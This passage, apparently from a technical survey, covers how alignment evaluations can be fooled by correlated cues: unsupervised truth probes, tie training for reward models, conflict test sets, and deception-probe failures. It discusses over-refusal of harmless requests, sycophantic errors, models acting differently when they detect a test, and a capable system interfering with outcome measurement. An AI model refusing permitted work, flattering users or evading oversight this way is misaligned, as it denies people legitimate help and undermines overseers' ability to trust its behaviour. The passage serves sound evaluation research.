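The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second discourages answering 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.8 give 1.13. The loss is the same if the probe calls every true statement false and every false one true, so the researchers still used labels to decide which end of the scale meant "true". With the direction chosen this way, the probe was about 4 points more accurate on average than the models' answers when asked directly.

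It was surprising that anyone could recover something like truth from unlabelled activations. But human belief and truth mostly coincide on these datasets, so the result did not show that the probe had found the model's knowledge.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss cannot single out truth. A probe can instead track any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of words. If the probe outputs $p_+ = 1$ and $p_- = 0$ when a question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't, both terms of the loss are zero for every question. Something other than the loss therefore has to favour truth, although the proof does not show that training will find such a probe.

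In their experiments, unsupervised methods often detected features other than the intended one. They asked Chinchilla-70B to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The accuracy of three unsupervised methods on the reviews fell to 50%. Two of them detected the added word instead, as did many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights.

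A more realistic version added the opinion of a character called Alice, again at random. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion and ignored the review, though the probes may only have been detecting whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the last word of the prompt. A probe trained with correct labels still worked well in all these experiments, so the activations still contained the information.

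CCS also made much the same predictions as principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the activations vary most and ignores consistency. This fits the feature-strength results, where labelled probes followed whichever feature changed the activations most.

Burns argues that a model probably represents only a few truth-like features, so a developer could list them all and pick out the model's own view with a few bits of extra information. For instance, on questions too hard for any human, a feature for "what people would say" should indicate uncertainty, while the feature for the model's own view might indicate confidence. Farquhar and colleagues expect the list to be long, because predicting text from the internet requires keeping track of what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe. These sets of beliefs are all roughly consistent, so stricter consistency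 tests may not rule them out. The proposed test for human belief would also fail wherever people are confidently wrong, as they are about the diamond.

### Unsupervised methods in 2025 and 2026

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for labels instead of a direction in the activations. Its algorithm starts with a few random labels and keeps revising them to find a set that is logically consistent and in which the model can predict each label from the others. For small training sets, fine-tuning on these labels can match fine-tuning on correct ones. But the method finds concepts that are already prominent in the model. When the researchers made up a preference for poems that mention the sun, the method did no better than guessing.

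In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of methods on harder data. Some methods used no labels, while others learned from an easy labelled task, such as judging which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that what they learned would carry over to the hard task.

When the prompts for mathematics problems included a character who agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, but nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness. Learning from the easy task did not prevent this.

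Two other problems are likely in practice. First, a developer who wants to detect malicious commands may have almost only safe examples to train on. When 99% or 100% of the examples were safe, only the probe trained on the easy task did well. It ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time with Llama 3.1 70B, but only 67% of the time with the 8B model. Second, the methods were about as confident on political value judgments, which have no agreed answer, as on mathematics.

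Canavan and colleagues tried combining many probes and adding labels from the easy task to the consistency loss. Both helped in some tests, but neither was reliable. They did not test methods that fine-tune the model, so the 2025 algorithm might do better than the probes. Their main worry is that a failure could go unnoticed, because developers would use these methods where they have no correct answers to check against.

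### Careful and careless judgment

In an online discussion of tie training, a critic asked how the method could separate "looks good to a fallible judge" from "is good" when developers can only observe what looks good. The method's developers replied that it is meant for cases where the labels are correct but the model generalizes badly from them, and that finding ties is a separate problem.

Another participant gave figures for the case where careful judges choose the ties and hurried judges label the ordinary pairs. The hurried judges' scores correlate with real quality at 0.8 and the careful judges' scores at 0.95, but the two groups share some errors. The developers agreed that ties cannot make a model's judgments better than those of the careful judges.

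A simple calculation shows how much this could help. Let $g$ be real quality, with a variance of 1. Let $a$ be the error that careful judges make, and suppose that hurried judges make the same error plus another, $b$. If the three are independent, the careful score is $g+a$, the hurried score is $g+a+b$, and the correlations give

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\mathrm{Var}(a)}} = 0.95, \qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\mathrm{Var}(a)+\mathrm{Var}(b)}} = 0.8.$$

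The variances are therefore about 0.11 for $a$ and 0.45 for $b$. Roughly four fifths of the hurried judges' error can be corrected, and careful judges also make the remaining error.

Ordinary pairs teach the model to weight $g$, $a$ and $b$ equally. In a tie, any lead in real quality comes with an equal deficit in $a$, so ties reduce the weight on $b$ but keep the weights on $g$ and $a$ equal. If margins are small and ties differ in $b$ as much as ordinary pairs do, the weight on $b$ falls to $1/(1+\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is the number of ties per ordinary pair. The last column assumes normal distributions.

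| Share of ties in the training data | Weight on $b$ | Correlation with real quality | Better of two responses scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.80 | 80% |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.87 | 83% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.90 | 86% |
| Limit of very many ties | 0 | 0.95 | 90% |

Ties can thus cut the rate of wrong choices from 20% to 10%, but adding more ties will not lower it further. A persuasive mistake that careful judges miss still raises the score as much as a real improvement of the same size. The remaining error may also matter more than one would expect from the 0.95 figure, because that figure describes ordinary responses, and a language model trained to score highly may find unusual ones with a large $a$ and a modest $g$. These numbers come from arithmetic, and one participant wanted a real test before drawing conclusions.

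### Information from outside the judgment

To correct the shared error, the developer needs information that does not contain it, such as whether a forecast later came true or a program ran for a year without crashing. Suppose the outcome of following a response is $g + c$, where $c$ is luck with a variance of 3. Its correlation with quality is only 0.5, well below the hurried judges' 0.8. But luck is unrelated to $a$ and $b$, so a model that learns to predict enough outcomes will put its weight on $g$ and none on either error. With plenty of data, a noisy measure with independent errors can therefore be better than an accurate one with a consistent bias.

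This assumes that the model can detect quality itself, and that persuasiveness does not affect the outcome. But patients may follow a confident recommendation more closely and recover for that reason. A capable system might also interfere with the measurement, as the thief did with the camera. Many outcomes also become known too late to train on, if at all.

Stronger judges could be experts with more time, or people with software tools or AI assistants. They help only to the extent that they notice what the current judges miss. Averaging ten judges who all make the error $a$ does not reduce $a$, so a less accurate judge who makes different errors may help more than another similar expert. AI judges trained on the same human ratings seem especially likely to share errors with those raters and with each other.

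Developers can deliberately make conflict examples from tasks with known answers. For a mathematics problem with a verified solution, they can pair a polished wrong answer with a clumsy correct one and label the pair with certainty. This approach assumes that what the model learns carries over to questions nobody can check. The results of Canavan and colleagues are discouraging about transfer from very easy tasks. Harder problems with known answers may transfer better. However, a model that gives the true answer to checkable questions and the most convincing answer to all others would fit all of these examples.

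## Testing whether a model has separated two concepts

To find out whether a remedy has worked, the developer needs a test set in which the correlation does not hold. Training loss and performance on a test set from the same source as the training data can't show this, because both are measured on data that contains the correlation.

### Filling all four cells

The test for the classifier that should separate code from prose needs Spanish programs, English programs, Spanish essays and English essays. Results on Spanish programs and English essays, where language and format pair up as they did in training, show whether the model can do the task at all. If the model mislabels English programs, it may be relying on language, but if it mislabels Spanish programs just as often, it is probably bad at recognizing code.

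The developer should report the conflict cells separately from the average and from each other. The table gives the accuracy of the four simple rules that fit perfectly confounded data. All four score 100% in the agreeing cells.

| Answer "code" when a passage is | English programs | Spanish essays | Test set with 5% conflict examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spanish | 0% | 0% | 95% |
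| Both Spanish and code | 0% | 100% | 97.5% |
| At least one of the two | 100% | 0% | 97.5% |

The last two rules score within 2.5 points of the correct one on the whole test set. They average 50% across the two conflict cells, the same as a model that guesses there, so readers need the separate score for each cell to see what such a model is doing.

The conflict cells, where one concept is present without the other, also need enough examples. In a test set of 1,000 passages, if the usual 5% are conflict cases, each of the two cells has about 25. If a model gets 20 of the 25 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 61% to 91%. With 400 passages in the cell and the same 80% score, the range narrows to 76% to 84%.

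New examples can bring in new correlations. If programs are shorter than essays in both the training data and the test, a model that relies on length will pass. The feature-strength study therefore matched passage lengths as well as topics in its test cells.

Someone also has to check both labels of every example, because a writer who meant to change one concept may have changed both or neither. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes such checks for 18 types of harmless training prompts that sound dangerous, including figures of speech and questions about history. One filter removes prompts that are actually harmful, and another removes prompts that the model did not answer helpfully. Only the first would suit a test set, because the second removes the prompts that the model wrongly refuses.

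### Contrast sets

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposes that a dataset's creators make small edits to some of its test examples, changing the correct label but keeping any accidental cues the same. An example and its edited versions form a *contrast set*. In the grid, such an edit usually moves an example from an agreeing cell to a conflict cell. Kaushik and colleagues revised film reviews in the same way, mainly for use as training data.

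One of the tasks was parsing, which means working out how the words in a sentence connect. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase describes the talks. If the sentence ends "with great urgency" instead, the phrase describes how they demanded them. A parser that has only learned that "with" tends to attach to "talks" will get the second sentence wrong.

Contrast consistency, the strictest score, counts a set as correct only if the model gets every example right, including the original. Suppose each set has two examples with opposite labels. A model whose answers don't change with the edits gets exactly one right in each set, so its accuracy is 50% but its consistency is 0%. Random guessing would give a consistency of 25%.

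| Task | Original examples | Edited examples | Whole set correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a text | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| Statements about pairs of images | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| Parsing of ambiguous phrases | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

The last column cannot be compared across tasks, because a larger set is harder to get entirely right. The sets for yes-or-no questions have nearly five edited examples on average, while those for film reviews and parsing have one. The parser got both versions right 17.3% of the time, compared with the roughly 30% ($0.647 \times 0.460$) expected if its errors on the two were independent. This suggests that it often gave the same answer before and after the edit.

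The edited examples were not simply harder, since the researchers themselves scored 94.3% on the original film reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones, although their score fell by 6.8 points on one reading task. For most datasets an edit took one to three minutes, so 1,000 examples would take 17 to 50 hours. Gardner and colleagues advise against choosing edits based on where a particular model fails, since the test would then fit that model's quirks. They also point out that a contrast set can show that a model has failed to learn a concept but not that it has succeeded, because nobody can write every possible edit.

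### Grammar and subject matter

Questions about one subject often share a grammatical pattern, so a model could learn to respond to the pattern instead of the meaning. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, tested this by fine-tuning OLMo-2 models on facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work, had its own sequence of parts of speech. The researchers then changed the wording, the grammar or both. The table shows how often the 13-billion-parameter model gave the answer it had learned.

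| Wording of the test prompt | Pattern from the same kind of fact | Pattern from another kind of fact |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | 84% | 50% |

The antonyms are the most revealing because a high score on them is a mistake. If a model answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Where is Paris undefined?", the verb has little effect on its answer. But grammar alone did not determine the answer, since random words in the same pattern seldom produced the learned one.

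The drop in the right-hand column is harder to interpret. The researchers worded every training pattern neutrally, roughly as "X has an association with Y", to avoid giving away the subject. The grammar may therefore have been the model's best clue to whether a sentence about a person called for a birthplace or an occupation, so some of the drop could reflect a reasonable inference from unusual training data.

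Shaib and colleagues also tested finished models on existing tasks, but these results are much weaker evidence than the controlled experiment. When classifying the sentiment of tweets, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% on synonym versions of familiar prompt patterns and 48% on synonym versions of unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%. However, the study counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording. Models tend to do worse on rewordings of prompts they have already failed, whatever the cause, so this sorting could produce a drop by itself. The samples also look tiny, since all of GPT-4o-mini's scores on familiar patterns are multiples of one eighth. Shaib and colleagues tested no reasoning models, and they call the GPT-4o results speculative because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the model trained on these tasks.

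### Harmful requests and alarming wording

Harmful requests often contain alarming words, and safety training can teach a model to refuse requests that contain them, even when the requests are harmless. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a harmless question about stopping a computer program. Refusing such requests is called over-refusal.

*XSTest* (2023), an early test for over-refusal, has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts for comparison. It found substantial over-refusal in several leading models of the time and attributed this to oversensitivity to particular words and phrases.

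In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), two of the defences tested against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, still showed this problem. They refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and programming questions on average, but raised the refusal rate on XSTest from 12.2% to about 20.6% and 28.3%. If 5% of a test set were XSTest prompts and the rest ordinary questions, even the worse defence would refuse only about 2.4% of the whole set.

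Over-refusal also affects people doing legitimate work. For *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend computer networks. Models refused requests with security-related keywords 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning.

A test of refusals needs separate labels for whether the model refused and whether its response was harmful, because, as *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) notes, a model that does not refuse has not necessarily complied. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports that substituting words removed between 8% and 20% of Qwen3.5 models' refusals to one set of harmful prompts, with the smallest effect in the largest model. In that 27-billion-parameter model, the refusal rate fell by 7.6 points but the share of harmful responses rose by only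 0.4 points, so counting only refusals would have greatly overestimated the danger.

Over-refusal tests cover only one of the two conflict cells, harmless requests with alarming wording. They leave out the other, harmful requests with calm wording. A model that refuses only when a request is both harmful and alarmingly worded would do perfectly on XSTest and still comply with every request in the second cell.

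Some over-refusal may come from models that represent the distinction between harmful and harmless requests but don't use it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) compared activations at two positions in a prompt. At the last token of the user's instruction, prompts clustered by whether they were harmful. At the last token of the whole input, which includes fixed markers after the instruction, they clustered by whether the model refused. A harmless request that the model refused could therefore cluster with harmless prompts at the first position and with refused prompts at the second.

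The researchers also changed the activations directly while asking a model whether a harmless prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. Pushing the activations in the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them in the refusal direction usually left it at "No". The first result is stronger evidence because "No" is also a typical refusal word, so the refusal direction may have made it more likely. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests barely changed the harmfulness signal, so a monitor that uses this signal might still work after such fine-tuning.

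### Warmth and agreement

The warmth experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues shows how much a result can depend on the text around a question. They asked the original and the warmer models the same factual questions, with and without a personal remark or a false belief such as "I think the answer is London".

| User's message | Additional errors by the warmer models |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 points |
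| Question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 points |
| Question and sadness | 11.9 points |
| Question and a false belief | 11 points |
| Question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

The tests of general knowledge and mathematics mostly did not detect this. Neither did a benchmark of harmful requests, which the warmer models refused about as often as the originals did. The warmer models gave shorter replies, but adjusting for length only reduced the 7.4-point gap to 7.0 points. Simply instructing the original models to be warm had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

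Sycophancy cannot fully explain the 11-point gap, because about two thirds of it was present even when the user stated no belief for the model to agree with. The design also leaves out users who state a correct belief, so it cannot detect a model that has learned to contradict everyone, which would do very well when the user's belief is false. A full test of agreement should vary both whether the user is right and whether the user sounds upset.

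### Deception and its usual surroundings

Probes for deception can score very well on data similar to their training data. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) reported accuracy above 90% for some models. It also reported between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions in the activations that could each help to detect deception. These directions might reflect a rich representation of deception or many cues that accompany it.

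Results on new data are much less consistent. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, scored deception probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen deceptive response above a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a lower score means the probe tends to rank honest responses above deceptive ones. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets. A standard probe trained on simple facts, each preceded by an instruction to be honest or deceptive, averaged 0.689 on the same datasets. It scored 0.374 on one where models are pressured to contradict facts they have learned.

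Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 such probes and found that the wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the facts in the training data explained 2.5%. Matching the instructions to the type of deception raised average performance to 0.797, but this is an upper limit because they picked the best probe for each dataset using its test results. A single probe chosen in advance averaged 0.721.

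von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the cues that probes use instead of truth. They had models play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician and collected 8,916 responses, pairing each character's false answer with the ordinary assistant's true one. At first, every false answer followed a character prompt and every true answer followed the ordinary prompt, so a probe could have scored perfectly by detecting the character prompt. The researchers then placed both answers after the character prompt.

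In another test, the true answer broke a formatting rule and the false answer followed it. A prompt might ask for 7 + 6 in square brackets, with "(13)" as the true answer and "[11]" as the false one. The table gives AUROC for distinguishing true from false answers with Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data for the probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character prompt | Formatting test |
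|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| The researchers' own mixture | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

On the formatting test, the first four probes mostly ranked the false answer as the true one, so they seem to have learned to detect whether an answer obeys instructions. Yet two of them did well when both answers came after the character prompt, even though the true answer disobeyed that prompt too. Obeying a formatting rule and staying in character are evidently different cues, so a probe may rely on one but not the other.

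Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe on true and false statements, plus questions where the prompt demanded a wrong answer. These questions fill a conflict cell because the true answer disobeys the instruction. The researchers acknowledge that the probe's perfect formatting score is unsurprising, since they designed the training data to remove that cue. Its score of 0.976 on character prompts is more informative.

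A score far below chance can look like evidence that a model has hidden the truth or no longer represents it. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows why this need not follow. In a simple game, a prompt tells the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those cases faces perfect confounding. With rivals they are always opposite, so

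$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed answer}} = 1.$$

For a model that always deceived rivals, a probe trained only on ally cases scored 0.006 for truth in the rival cases, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both kinds of case scored 1.000 for truth on the same activations, so they did contain the information. However, the second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may only have read a stored copy of the bit from the prompt.

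Jayabahu also found that training a new probe can distort comparisons of models or prompts over time. For one prompt, a newly trained probe scored 0.080 in the rival cases and an older probe scored 0.986, although both scored perfectly in the ally cases. A developer who trains a new probe for every version of a model could therefore mistake a change in the probe for a change in the model.

### How training on one value shifts others

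A developer who tests one pair of concepts at a time has to know which pairs to worry about. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured side effects more broadly. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and fine-tuned copies of four base models on 49 of them, one value per copy. They tested each copy on all 66 values, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflict.

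Let $a$ be how strongly the model's actions follow a value before training, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $a'$ the same measure afterwards. The shift is

$$G = \begin{cases}\dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \ge a,\\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a.\end{cases}$$

If training on empathy raises a model's score for honesty from 0.6 to 0.8, it closes half of the remaining gap and $G = 0.5$. If the score falls to 0.3, $G = -0.5$. The full results for each model and training method form a table with 49 rows and 66 columns.

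The researchers also tried to predict these shifts before training. The similarity between written descriptions of two values barely predicted the actual shifts, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The best methods compared the model's activations on responses that follow or oppose each value, and reached 0.45. Similarity measures could reach at most about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on empathy may affect honesty more than training on honesty affects empathy. A correlation of 0.45 could help a developer decide which side effects to test for first, but it is too low to replace the tests.

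Liu and colleagues left out 116 pairs of values with very similar descriptions because it is difficult to write scenarios in which such values conflict. The study therefore doesn't directly test which value a model would favour in those pairs, which may be the hardest to separate.

### What these tests miss

A test can only rule out correlated concepts that somebody thought of. Von Klinski and colleagues had three such tests, for formatting, answers that the context made more likely, and beliefs that a character holds privately. With Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three, but it scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt. The probe must have been responding to some other cue, which nobody has identified.

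Edits may also change more than the developer intended. If a rewritten request sounds both more urgent and more alarming, the developer can't tell which change caused a refusal. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) guards against this by first rewriting harmless requests in natural language, with instructions to add no urgency, secrecy or sensitive words. A separate step then adds the features that might trigger a refusal. The plain rewrites could also serve as a control. If they alone change how often a model refuses, part of any later effect comes from the rewriting.

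A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Being in a test is then another correlated concept, which the developer cannot vary because every test example shares it. A model could score perfectly on all four combinations of the two concepts and still use the intended concept only when it detects an evaluation. More realistic tests are harder to detect, and samples from real use let the developer partly compare behavior inside and outside tests, but real conversations rarely have verified labels.

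Finally, a model's statements about its values may not match its conduct. The two Charter models, for example, gave similar answers in conversation but assigned crews very differently. Scenarios that force a choice test conduct more directly than questions about values do. But a model that picks the honest option in a written scenario might not do so when working with real tools and accounts, so the developer has to test it there too.
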